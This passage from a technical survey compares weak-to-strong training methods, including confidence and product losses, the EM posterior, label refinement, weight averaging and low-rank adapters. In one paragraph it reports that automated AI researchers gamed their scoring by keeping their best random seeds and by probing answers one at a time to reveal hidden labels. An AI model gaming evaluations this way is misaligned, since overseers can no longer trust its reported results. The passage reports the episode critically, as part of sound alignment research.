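The student trains on a mixture of the weak label and its own prediction, hardened to 0 or 1 at a threshold. Suppose the label gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, and the mixing weight α and the threshold are both 0.5. The target is then 0.4 if the student currently favours "no" and 0.9 if it favours "yes". A student that could adjust each answer separately would settle at one of these two values, depending on which side of the threshold it started from. When α is 0.5, the same holds for any label that isn't completely certain, so a prediction on the opposite side of the threshold from the label can stay there.

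This effect requires hardening the student's answer. If the developer used s in place of h and held the target constant during each update, the student would stop moving only when s equalled w. Ordinary fine-tuning would take it to the same point in larger steps.

Burns and colleagues raised α, the weight on the student's own answers, steadily from zero over the first 20% of training. It reached 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Training on the language tasks took two passes through the data, so the increase lasted for about 40% of the first pass. The student had therefore learned from many weak labels by the time α reached its final value. In effect, the loss anchors the student to its answers from early in fine-tuning instead of to its pretrained prior. This could help, since a student often learns what the task is before it learns the supervisor's errors.

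The threshold also changes during training. Burns and colleagues set it for each batch of 32 examples so that exactly half of the student's predictions were above it. If the student gave "yes" a probability above 0.5 on 24 of the 32, only the 16 highest would count as "yes" and the other 8 would become "no". This helps stop a student that starts to favour one answer from reinforcing that tendency. The adjustment made little difference for most models and datasets, but it improved the results significantly in a few cases.

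The threshold gives the student the true proportion of "yes" answers, which the researchers knew was half because they had balanced the datasets. For unbalanced data, they suggest estimating the proportion from the weak labels, which would build in any bias the supervisor has towards one answer. They also consider the adjustment practical only when there are few possible answers, so it does not carry over to written text.

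### When the confidence loss helps

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Burns and colleagues had tuned their methods only on smaller models and on 8 of the 22 datasets, so they did not get this result by tuning the settings for the largest student. The students also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. In a few cases, a student agreed with the true answers more often than with the supervisor whose labels it had trained on.

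The loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students. It also helped little, or hurt performance, when the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor, and on datasets where larger models did worse even with true labels. In these cases the student's prediction is less likely to be better than the label, so reinforcing it is less likely to help. The loss was not the best method for chess puzzles or chatbot comparisons either.

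EleutherAI found only weak evidence that the loss function helps with an 8-billion-parameter student. The loss function beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets that had a gap to recover. If it made no difference, it would win on at least 16 of them only about 1.3% of the time, but that calculation leaves out the size of each difference. A paired t-test, which compares the average difference with its variation across datasets, gave a p-value of 0.135, and a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences by size, gave 0.079. Neither is below the usual cutoff of 0.05. The evidence is weaker on these tests because the differences tended to be larger on the five datasets where the loss function did worse. EleutherAI notes that its models were in the size range where the original study had also found little effect.

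*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tested the loss with a 14-billion-parameter student from Alibaba's Qwen family and two supervisors. The table shows the PGR on science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and reading comprehension that requires common sense (CosmosQA). It also includes two methods discussed below.

| Supervisor and dataset | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Product loss | Selective method |
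|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 0.04 | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

As a supervisor, GPT-2 was about 65% accurate on both SciQ and BoolQ, but the confidence loss helped the student on SciQ and hurt it on BoolQ. The likely reason is that the student had more relevant knowledge on SciQ. With plain fine-tuning, it was 13 percentage points more accurate than GPT-2 on SciQ but only 1 point more accurate on BoolQ. On BoolQ, the confidence loss made the student more confident in answers that were hardly better than the labels, and its accuracy fell to 62%, below GPT-2's. The pattern is less clear with the stronger supervisor.

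The weight given to the model's own predictions also matters. *Generalizing Trust* (2025) trained students for properties such as fairness and robustness, and their performance tended to fall as the maximum weight, α, rose from 0 to 1. In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, a weight of 0.2 slightly improved GPT-2 students at judging which replies were harmless. The paper used a low weight because the confidence loss can be unstable with small batches.

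Burns and colleagues found a large improvement at the largest gap in model size, but the other experiments used smaller models and found anything from moderate gains to harm. A developer could not tell from the weak labels alone which result to expect. When Burns and colleagues put the weak label in the prompt, the loss still helped on several tasks, but the average PGR stayed close to zero.

### Multiplying the probabilities

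Burns and colleagues also tried a product loss, which multiplies the probabilities that the label and the student give to each answer, then rescales them to add up to 1. For "yes", the target is

ws / ( ws + (1 − w)(1 − s) ).

If the weak label w is 0.7 and the student's prediction s is 0.8, the target is about 0.90. Bayes' rule would give the same result if the student's prediction were the prior and the label came from an independent supervisor who is right 70% of the time. But the student's prediction changes during training. Once it reaches 0.90, the same label moves the target to about 0.95, so the method counts the same evidence repeatedly. With unlimited training, the student would become certain of whichever answer has the higher probability in the weak label.

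The product loss can still protect the student during a short training run, because it changes confident answers slowly. The gradient on the student's log-odds is proportional to the difference between the target and s. If s is 0.01 and w is 0.7, the target is about 0.023, a difference of 0.013. Under plain fine-tuning the difference would be 0.69, about 50 times as large.

In preliminary experiments, the product loss consistently beat plain fine-tuning on two language tasks but did much worse than the confidence loss. In the table above, however, the two losses are close except on CosmosQA with the stronger supervisor, where the product loss did better. The product loss does not need a threshold that depends on the rest of the batch, so Burns and colleagues suggest that developers could adapt it for written answers. Replacing the product with a geometric mean gave no improvement. With the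 geometric mean as the target, the student's prediction stops changing only when it equals the label, so the student ends up where plain fine-tuning would take it.

### Choosing a source for each question

Both losses apply the same mixing rule to every question, even though the student may know some answers much better than others. The selective method in the table instead trains a classifier to predict whether the student knows the answer. The training data are the student's answers to questions from another dataset, marked against the true answers. If the classifier's probability is above 0.8, the method uses the student's own answer as the label. Otherwise it uses the weak label, moved slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

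For example, the classifier gave a probability of 99.6% to the proposed answer "cancer" for a question about an unregulated cell cycle. It gave only 13.4% to "acid snow" for a question about what forms when nitrogen and sulfur oxides dissolve in rain.

The selective method had the highest PGR in all six rows of the table. With the Qwen supervisor, removing the classifier lowered its PGR from 0.71 to 0.63 on SciQ, from 0.41 to 0.31 on BoolQ and from 0.45 to 0.21 on CosmosQA. But the classifier needs some true labels, even if they come from a different dataset. It also has to detect the student's mistakes on new questions, and the student may be confident in its answer when the mistake is a popular misconception. None of the three datasets tests whether the classifier can detect mistakes of that kind.

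### The EM posterior method

The EM posterior, from Anthropic's research, is a method for weighing the two sources without any true labels. It combines a prior from the strong model with a learned model of when the supervisor errs. Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe it in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, where nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked as automated researchers. The copies proposed ways to improve weak-to-strong training, ran their own experiments and shared the results, and the EM posterior was one of the methods they found.

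The task was to choose the better of two chatbot replies, A and B. Before any fine-tuning, the method measures the strong base model's preference. It records the log-probability of "A" minus that of "B" using several prompts, and repeats each prompt with the replies in the opposite order. Suppose the margin in favour of a reply is 1.2 when that reply comes first and −0.4 when it comes second. Averaging the two cancels the model's tendency to prefer the first reply and gives a margin of 0.4, or a probability of about 0.6. The variation between margins shows how stable the preference is.

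Next, the method estimates two error rates for each question. Let a be the probability that the supervisor picks A when A is better, and b the probability that it picks A when B is better. Both can depend on the supervisor's confidence, the strong model's average margin, the stability of that margin, and whether the two models agree. If the prior gives probability p to A being better, then

P(supervisor picks A) = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

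The method chooses the error rates that make the supervisor's labels most likely under this formula. It doesn't need true labels because it uses the strong model's prior in their place.

Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the label. If the supervisor picks B, the odds in favour of A become

p / (1 − p) × (1 − a) / (1 − b).

Suppose p is 0.8, so the prior odds are 4 to 1, and the supervisor picks B. The table shows how the result depends on the estimated error rates. (The numbers are invented.)

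| Estimated reliability of the supervisor | a | b | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| No better than chance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Right 70% of the time | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Right 95% of the time | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

A label changes the prior only if it is reliable, and a reliable label can even overturn the prior. The strength of the anchor therefore varies by question, which is not possible with a single-weight KL penalty.

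The method keeps the resulting probabilities near certainty where the evidence is strong and softens them elsewhere. It fine-tunes a student on these labels, re-estimates the error rates from the student's predictions, and recomputes the labels. It does this twice, and the labels change only between rounds of training. EM (expectation-maximization) is a standard procedure that alternates between estimating unknown answers and estimating the model that connects them to the data. At test time, the developer needs only the final student.

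Errors in the prior can distort the estimated error rates. Suppose that on one recognizable kind of question the strong model gives 0.95 probability to the wrong answer, while the supervisor always gives the right one. The error rates that best explain these labels are those of a supervisor who would give the same answer whatever the truth. The method therefore treats the labels as uninformative, and the posterior stays at 0.95 for the wrong answer even though every weak label contradicts it.

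### Results of the Anthropic experiment

The supervisor was a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, and the student was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods: training on all the weak labels, training only on the high-confidence ones, zero-shot unsupervised elicitation, and training the strong model to write critiques that help the supervisor. The best of these had a PGR of 0.23 on the chat comparisons. The EM posterior reached 0.78, and the best method the automated researchers found reached 0.97. Some test questions came from the same datasets as the training examples, and others came from different datasets.

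The comparison favours the automated researchers, who worked for 800 hours in total and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. The scores came from true labels, so the test set helped to select the methods. If a method's PGR varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, say, the best of 100 runs would typically be about 0.13 above the average, even with no real improvement. Wen and colleagues report that some of the automated researchers tried many random seeds and kept the best. Others changed one answer at a time to see whether the score rose, which revealed the true label. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same work, says that the team detected and disqualified such entries. Even without those entries, the automated researchers still had the ordinary advantage of choosing methods by their test scores.

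Tests on new tasks are more informative. The researchers applied two of the successful methods to judging mathematics solutions and computer code, allowing changes only to the methods' settings. The most effective method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this second method relied heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker on code. That description fits the EM posterior, but neither account names the method. Whichever method it was, the result shows that relying on a poor prior can make performance worse.

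Wen and colleagues also tried the EM posterior with Claude Sonnet 4 on a set of chat comparisons, using Anthropic's production training system. The best configuration improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method in this trial as the most effective, but the more detailed account identifies it as the EM posterior, which had a lower PGR than some other methods.

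The researchers attribute the failure to the base model's preferences between the replies, which were too weak to correct the labels. When the prior is close to 0.5, the posterior depends almost entirely on the supervisor. The researchers suspect that they did not draw out the model's knowledge well enough. They asked only for a single "A" or "B" without letting the model reason first, and they did not compare the probabilities it assigned to the replies themselves.

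### Letting the strong model rewrite the labels

For written answers, mixing can go wrong in another way. Suppose a developer wants a strong model to answer like a pirate, and the supervisor has the right style but often gets the facts wrong. If the student trains on a mixture of the supervisor's answers and the strong model's own, it sees some examples with the right style and others with the right facts, but it needs both in the same answer.

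Somerstep and colleagues avoid this with label refinement. They prompt the strong model with several questions and the supervisor's answers, then ask it a new question. The model takes the style from the examples and supplies the content itself. They then fine-tune the strong model on many such answers, without the examples in the prompt. When they asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the supervisor, Falcon 7B, answered in pirate style that it was John Wayne. GPT-3.5, given the supervisor's answers to other questions as examples, correctly named Paul Newman in the same style.

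The researchers compared refinement with two other ways to train GPT-4o-mini. One was bootstrapping, in which the supervisor trains an intermediate model that then trains the student. The other gave each training question two answers, one from the supervisor and one from the strong model. This was a substitute for the confidence loss, which they could not implement because OpenAI does not let customers change the training loss. The substitute mixes the two sources with a fixed target, so the comparison does not show how the real confidence loss would have performed.

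GPT-4o scored the content and style of the answers from 1 to 10. The table gives the average scores across four supervisors on small versions of TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness.

| Training method | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval content | AlpacaEval style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label refinement | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Bootstrapping | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
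| Both models' answers | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

Using both models' answers kept the content good but lost most of the supervisor's style, whereas bootstrapping kept the style but not the quality of the content. Refinement came closest to combining the supervisor's style with the student's knowledge, although on AlpacaEval it transferred less of the style than bootstrapping did.

Refinement also helped with mathematics problems, where the supervisors had trained on correct solutions. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo directly on the supervisors' answers often made it worse than the original model, while training it on refined answers made it clearly better than the original. For GPT-4o-mini, refinement was better than direct training but improved only a little on the original model.

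### Errors that remain with unlimited labels

Somerstep and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why refinement can do better than an average. They treat the strong model as a mixture of concepts, such as a pirate persona and an ordinary one, each of which would answer a question differently. The supervisor uses the right concept but answers less accurately. Suppose the developer trains on weak labels with a penalty of weight η that pulls the student towards the strong model's original average answer. If the squared errors of the supervisor and the strong model are E₁ and E₂, the student's expected squared error is at least

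E₁ / (1 + η)² + η² E₂ / (1 + η)²,

plus a term that is never negative. When both errors are 1 and η is 1, this lower bound is 0.5. An average can therefore be better than either source, but more labels will not bring its error down to zero.

With refinement, the strong model infers which concept the supervisor's examples are meant to show. In the simplified model, the error from choosing the wrong concept shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt. The rate depends on the square of how closely the supervisor's version of the concept matches the true one, so if the match is half as close, the prompt needs about four times as many examples for the same error.

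The proof assumes that the supervisor's mistakes do not resemble other concepts the strong model has learned. This assumption is reasonable for a pirate who misremembers a film's cast, but less so for a supervisor who believes common health myths. The strong model was probably trained on many texts by people who share those beliefs. It could infer from the examples that it should answer as those people would, and its refined labels would then repeat the myths more fluently.

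Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, show that refinement leaves some error even without this problem. For any fixed number of examples in the prompt, the strong model will usually give some probability to the wrong concept. If it chooses the ordinary persona 5% of the time, about 5% of the refined labels will have the wrong style, whether the developer collects a hundred labels or a million. Longer prompts can reduce this share, so the result is compatible with the earlier theorem. But the strong model also does not know how the supervisor tends to err, so it may mistake an error for evidence of a different concept.

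The researchers describe an idealized procedure that avoids the remaining error. It groups the strong model's own answers by concept, uses the weak labels only to identify the right group, and trains the student on the strong model's answers from that group. They prove that, under their assumptions, the student's answers approach the correct ones as the amount of data increases.

One experiment tested a simple version on the persona task, with GPT-4o-mini as the student. The method assumed that the strong model already produced some answers with the desired persona and some without. It grouped the answers with a standard clustering algorithm and kept the group most similar to the weak labels. The student learned the persona and lost no accuracy. Refinement also preserved accuracy but did not fully transfer the persona, and direct training on the weak labels reduced accuracy.

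Somerstep and colleagues warn that the procedure may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. A pirate's answers are easy to separate from ordinary ones because they use different words. For the procedure to correct a misconception, the strong model's true answers would have to form a separate group, and the weak labels would have to resemble that group more than the one containing the misconception.

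## Whether averaging weights with the base model removes supervisor errors

Weight interpolation averages the student's weights with the base model's after training, so developers can try any number of mixing ratios without training again. They hope the averaged model will still do the task, but without the supervisor's errors. However, the best evidence for the method comes from image classifiers trained on standard labels, where fine-tuning harms the model in a different way.

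### WiSE-FT

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) introduced WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning) in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. They worked mainly with CLIP, a model pretrained on web images and their captions. CLIP can classify a picture zero-shot by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a lemon" and choosing the closest match.

The first step is ordinary fine-tuning, in this case on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The second step averages each parameter with its original value:

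θ = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁,

where θ₀ holds the parameters of the zero-shot model and θ₁ those of the fine-tuned one. If fine-tuning moved a parameter from 0.20 to 0.30, an α of 0.5 sets it to 0.25. The result is a single model of the same size, so it costs no more to run.

Wortsman and colleagues tested the averaged model on ImageNet and on five other datasets of the same kinds of objects in different kinds of pictures. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for a large CLIP model.

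| Test images | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Averaged (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| Sketches | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| Photographs that fooled an older classifier | 77.6 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
| Mean of the five other datasets | 73.3 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning improved the model on ImageNet but made it worse on unfamiliar pictures. Averaging its weights with the base model's more than made up for this loss, and the averaged model outperformed both the base and fine-tuned models.

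On six other distribution shifts, averaging with an α of 0.5 raised accuracy or a similar score by between 1.7 and 23.2 points over the fine-tuned model, and it lowered the score by at most 0.3 points on data like the training set. Averaging helped even where the zero-shot model was poor. The zero-shot model scored 15.5 at recognizing animals from wildlife cameras in new places, while the fine-tuned model scored 39.9 and the averaged model scored 46.1.

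The averaged model does not always beat the zero-shot model, though. On a test with frames from videos, accuracy was 95.8% zero-shot, 66.5% after fine-tuning and 89.7% after averaging. Averaging recovered about 23 of the 29 points lost to fine-tuning, so a developer who cared only about those videos would have done better not to fine-tune.

The choice of α mattered little on average. Wortsman and colleagues compared α = 0.5 with the best α for two CLIP models, each fine-tuned in two ways. On a score that weighted ImageNet and the mean of the other five datasets equally, the best α improved on 0.5 by 0 to 0.4 points. On a single dataset, the improvement was up to 2.4 points. They recommend 0.5 when a developer has no other information.

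Finding the best α required true labels from the test data. A developer with only ImageNet data would have chosen an α between 0.6 and 0.7 for the large model, where ImageNet accuracy peaked at 87.1%. Accuracy on the other datasets peaked at 0.35 and was 1.4 to 2.5 points lower in the range the developer would have chosen. Tuning α on data that resemble the training set therefore keeps the model closer to the fine-tuned one than is best for other data. Tuning on held-out weak labels would probably push α higher still, because the student scores better on those labels when it repeats the supervisor's errors.

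### Why an average can work in a nonlinear network

Averaging the parameters of two networks usually gives a network that doesn't work. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a and then by b. It multiplies the input by 6 when a = 2 and b = 3, and also when a = −2 and b = −3. Averaging these two versions makes both parameters zero, so the output is always zero. Something similar happens in large networks. Wortsman and colleagues note that the average of two networks trained from separate random starting points does no better than an untrained one.

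Fine-tuning usually changes the base model's parameters only slightly. Suppose it moves a from 2 to 2.2 and b from 3 to 3.1, so that the network multiplies its input by 6.82 instead of 6. The averaged parameters, 2.1 and 3.05, multiply the input by 6.405, while averaging the two models' outputs would multiply it by 6.41. Over such a small change, the network's output is almost a linear function of its parameters.

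Wortsman and colleagues prove that if this linear approximation were exact, averaging the parameters would be the same as averaging the outputs. In practice the two differ somewhat. Their more general, empirical finding is that on ImageNet and the five other datasets, the averaged model was at least as accurate for every α as a linear interpolation between the two models' accuracies. They leave the reason for this as an open problem.

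### Three questions and one mixing weight

The calculation is exact when fine-tuning changes only a linear classifier on top of fixed features. The score for each answer is then a weighted sum of the features, so averaging the weights averages the scores. With two possible answers, the log-odds are the difference between the two scores. Let p be the probability that the base model gives to the true answer and q the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to it. The averaged model's probability s satisfies

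ln(s / (1 − s)) = (1 − α) ln(p / (1 − p)) + α ln(q / (1 − q)).

This is the geometric mean that one form of KL penalty produces, with the fine-tuned model's prediction in place of the weak label.

This example uses three questions with invented probabilities. On the first, the base model gives the true answer a probability of 0.8, but the student learns a supervisor's error during fine-tuning, which lowers this to 0.1. On the second, the base model gives the true answer 0.4, and learning from the labels raises this to 0.9. On the third, the base model favors a popular falsehood and gives the true answer only 0.1, which correct labels raise to 0.8. The table shows the averaged model's probability for the true answer to each question.

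| Question | α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.7 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned supervisor error | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Useful lesson | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Corrected popular falsehood | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

When the two models disagree, the averaged answer changes at

α = L(p) / ( L(p) − L(q) ),

where L stands for the log-odds. For the first question this is 1.386 / (1.386 + 2.197), or 0.39, and the answer is right only if α is lower. The second question needs an α above 0.16 and the third an α above 0.61. Any value between 0.16 and 0.39 keeps the useful lesson and removes the supervisor's error, but it also brings back the falsehood. No α gets all three right, and the recommended 0.5 gets only the second.

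A single α could answer both the first and third questions correctly if the base model were relatively more confident where it is right. For example, if it gave the true answer to the first question a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.8, the upper limit on α for that question would rise from 0.39 to 0.68, and any α between 0.61 and 0.68 would answer all three questions correctly. Interpolation therefore depends on whether the two models' relative confidence indicates which one is right.

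In image experiments by Wortsman and colleagues, the averaged model tended to follow whichever of the two original models was more confident. They measured confidence as the gap between a model's highest and second-highest scores. The zero-shot model was more confident on the shifted datasets, which contained unfamiliar pictures, and the fine-tuned classifier was more confident on ImageNet. When the two disagreed, the averaged model followed the zero-shot model more often on every shifted dataset except one, which its creators had built to resemble ImageNet closely. On ImageNet, it followed the fine-tuned classifier more often.

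Weak labels may reverse this advantage. On ImageNet, training made the fine-tuned classifier confident, so its predictions usually prevailed over the base model's. This helped because most of the labels were correct. A student answering questions like those in its training set is in the same position, but if its labels contain a systematic error, training will make it confident in the error too, and an α of 0.5 may well preserve it. Averaging is more likely to remove errors that the student has learned only weakly, or errors on questions unlike those the supervisor labelled.

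### Interpolation compared with other anchors

Wortsman and colleagues also tried to get the same benefit by changing how they fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model. They varied the learning rate and the number of epochs, stopped early, and penalized the squared distance from the base model's parameters. None of these changes matched the best combinations of accuracy on ImageNet and the other datasets that they reached by varying α. The settings were also hard to choose, because two learning rates that differed by a factor of ten gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other but differed by as much as 8 points on the other datasets.

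When they trained only a linear classifier, they also tried a fixed target that mixed the true label with the zero-shot prediction, which is equivalent to a KL penalty. Interpolation did at least as well as the other methods tested and needed less computation than some of them. The comparison is useful because it tests several anchors on one task, but it measures how well they preserve accuracy on new kinds of pictures and doesn't involve a weak supervisor.

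Interpolation adds less if training already includes a good anchor. In *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023) address the problem that a model may learn to recognize a butterfly by the flowers it usually sits on. They cover parts of each training image, fill the gaps with pieces of other images, and train the student to represent these altered images as the pretrained model does. Averaging the resulting model with the zero-shot one "hardly improves" the balance between performance on familiar and unfamiliar images. Xiao and colleagues suggest that their training may produce an essentially different kind of model. A simpler explanation is that their training had already preserved what interpolation would have restored. EleutherAI similarly gained little from adding a fourth anchor to the three it was using.

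### Moving averages during training

A developer can also average a model's weights while it trains. An exponential moving average keeps a second set of parameters, μ, and updates it after every step:

μₜ = β μₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) θₜ.

Here θₜ is the current model and β, the decay, is slightly below 1. If μ starts at the base model's parameters, then after T steps the base model has a weight of β^T in the average. Wortsman and colleagues show that this is exactly the same as averaging the models from the training run and then interpolating the result with the base model, using α = 1 − β^T.

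Whether a moving average works as an anchor depends on the decay, β. After 1,000 steps with a β of 0.999, the base model makes up 37% of the average. With a β of 0.99, it makes up 0.004%, and the average covers little more than the last few hundred steps. Many implementations also correct for the starting point, which removes the base model from the average.

Burns and colleagues tried an exponential moving average of the student's parameters in their weak-to-strong experiments and saw no improvement over plain fine-tuning. They did not test interpolation with the base model. Unless their average started from the base model and changed very slowly, it combined checkpoints that had all learned from the same weak labels. Averaging those checkpoints can smooth out the noise between steps, but it cannot remove an error they share.

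The same applies to averaging several fine-tuned models. *Model soups* (2022) found that such averages did better than any interpolation between the base model and a single fine-tuned model. Interpolating the averages with the base model further improved accuracy on unfamiliar pictures. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes work closer to the problem of faulty labels, which divided biased training data among several models and then merged them to preserve more of their other abilities. Merging should dilute any bias that only some of the models picked up.

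### Averaging against the alignment tax

For language models, the main evidence comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which can make a model lose other abilities, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. Lin, Lin and colleagues trained OpenLLaMA-3B, an openly available model, to write replies that scored well with a reward model (*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, 2023). As the reward rose, the model got steadily worse at translation and reading comprehension. It got better at common-sense questions at first, then worse.

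One study compared weight interpolation with early stopping, penalties on changes to the parameters, low-rank adaptation, and a penalty on changes to the model's output probabilities. Every method reduced the loss of skill from fine-tuning but gave up some reward. For a given amount of retained skill, interpolation lost less reward than nearly all the others. A separate comparison with a KL penalty on the reward led to a similar conclusion.

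The effect of averaging depended on which layers were averaged. When the researchers averaged only the first third of the network, both the reward and the other abilities improved. They suggest this is because the early layers hold features useful for many tasks, such as good representations of words. They then gave each third its own α and searched for the combination with the highest reward at a given average α. With an average of 0.2, which in their formula gives the RLHF model only a fifth of the weight, this slightly improved Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, on every measure. Its win rate against GPT-4, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, and its reading comprehension score rose from 37.5 to 38.9.

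These results show that interpolation can preserve skills. They are weaker evidence that it removes a supervisor's errors, because the study treats any fall in reward as worse performance. If the reward model were wrong about some replies, a lower reward could mean that averaging had removed what the student learned from those mistakes. The search for the best α in each part of the network has the same weakness, as it would favour layers that had learned to exploit a faulty reward. The experiment also did not test a return to the base model, because the anchor was an instruction-tuned model.

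*Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) reports the same trade-off. Merging an RLHF model with the model it started from restored its scores on language benchmarks but reduced its reward. The paper therefore proposes merging the two at every training step, and reports that this increases the reward while still reducing the loss in benchmark scores.

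*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) moves the anchor instead of the student, using a KL penalty whose target lies between the initial model and the current one. On all three datasets tested, this method earned more reward at a lower divergence than methods with a fixed anchor. But the paper measures the new method's divergence partly from the current model, so some of the advantage may come from the measurement. As with the confidence loss, the method's target can also absorb the student's errors.

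### Extrapolation past the fine-tuned model

*Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) found that moving in the opposite direction from interpolation can also help, which suggests that interpolation does not always help. Its method, ExPO, draws a line from the weights of a model trained on example replies to the weights of the same model after preference training, then continues past the second point. This corresponds to an α above 1 in the interpolation formula. Despite the title, the method does not involve labels from a weaker model. Without further training, ExPO improved openly available chat models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters on two tests of how well they answer users' requests.

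The paper's explanation is that extrapolation amplifies the reward signal learned in training. It would amplify a supervisor's errors in the same way. In the example above, an α of 1.5 raises the probability of the true answer from 0.80 to 0.96 where the supervisor corrected a falsehood, and lowers it from 0.10 to 0.02 where the supervisor was wrong. Extrapolation can also complete a change that training left unfinished, whether the labels were right or wrong. If correct labels had raised the probability of a true answer only from 0.1 to 0.4, an α of 1.5 would raise it to 0.62 and change the model's answer.

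The two sets of findings are compatible because interpolation helped models keep abilities that their new training did not cover, while extrapolation helped them do more of what that training rewarded. Neither result gives a developer with unreliable labels a reason to prefer interpolation or extrapolation.

### An experiment with weak labels

None of these studies shows how averaging weights with the base model affects errors learned from a weak supervisor, and direct tests on weak or noisy labels seem to be scarce. Such a test would take little compute. A researcher could average the weights of the base model and a student from an ordinary weak-to-strong run, then measure accuracy against the true answers as α goes from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. The two models would need the same output layer. A classifier added for fine-tuning has no pretrained counterpart, so the student would have to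 answer with words whose probabilities the base model already predicts.

A rise in overall accuracy would not be enough to show that averaging removes supervisor errors, because averaging can also help models trained on standard labels. On seven image datasets with such labels, Wortsman and colleagues found that an α of 0.5 raised accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 points even on the kind of data the model had trained on. The researcher should therefore average the ceiling model with the base model in the same way and see whether the student gains more. Another student, trained on labels with the same number of randomly placed errors, would show whether systematic errors are harder to remove than random ones. Students trained with a KL penalty or stopped early could be compared with the averaged student, provided their predictions ended up equally far from the base model's.

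The most informative measurement would split the test questions by whether the base model or the supervisor was right before training. Lowering α should restore correct answers where only the base model was right and remove them where only the supervisor was right, which includes some questions about popular misconceptions. The researcher would also have to fix α in advance, for example at 0.5, or choose it without true labels. Interpolation would be worth using if, at that value, it restored clearly more correct answers than it removed.

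## Whether limiting the update keeps errors out: linear probes and low-rank adapters

Weight interpolation undoes part of what fine-tuning changed. A developer can instead limit what training can change, by freezing most of the model or allowing only simple changes to its weights. This keeps a supervisor's errors out if copying them takes a more complicated change than learning the task does.

### What each limit lets the student learn

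A linear probe leaves the whole model frozen. For a yes-or-no question, it takes the activations x₁ to x_d from one layer and learns a weight for each:

log-odds of "yes" = a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d + b.

With 4,096 activations, the probe has only 4,097 parameters, but it can learn any distinction that a weighted sum of the activations captures. If the model represents "this claim is true" and "this claim sounds familiar" equally clearly, the probe can learn either one, depending on the labels.

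Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes the model's internal weights, but only in a few directions. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, write the fine-tuned matrix as

W = W₀ + γAB,

where W₀ is the frozen pretrained matrix, A has r columns, B has r rows and γ is a scaling factor. B usually starts at zero, so the student begins as an exact copy of the base model. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank r of 8, A and B have 32,768 entries each. Training adjusts these 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many.

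The rank limits how many directions the update uses, but not how far it goes in them. At rank 1, the update adds u(v·x) to the layer's output, where x is the layer's input and u and v are vectors the student learns. Suppose v·x is 1 when a health warning sounds familiar and 0 otherwise, and u pushes the answer towards "yes". This rank-1 update can make the student accept every familiar warning. Memorizing a thousand unrelated mistakes would generally take many more directions, because the update would have to pick out each question separately.

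Linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT) limits the update only at the start of training. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar and colleagues train a linear probe and then fine-tune the whole model with the probe as its output layer. An output layer with random weights makes large errors at first, and ordinary fine-tuning reduces them partly by distorting the pretrained features. If the output layer already fits the labels, the features need to change less. On image datasets with standard labels, average accuracy on data unlike the training data was 59.3% for full fine-tuning, 66.2% for the probe alone and 68.9% for LP-FT. With weak labels, however, the probe may learn some of the supervisor's errors before fine-tuning begins.

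### What a tight limit costs

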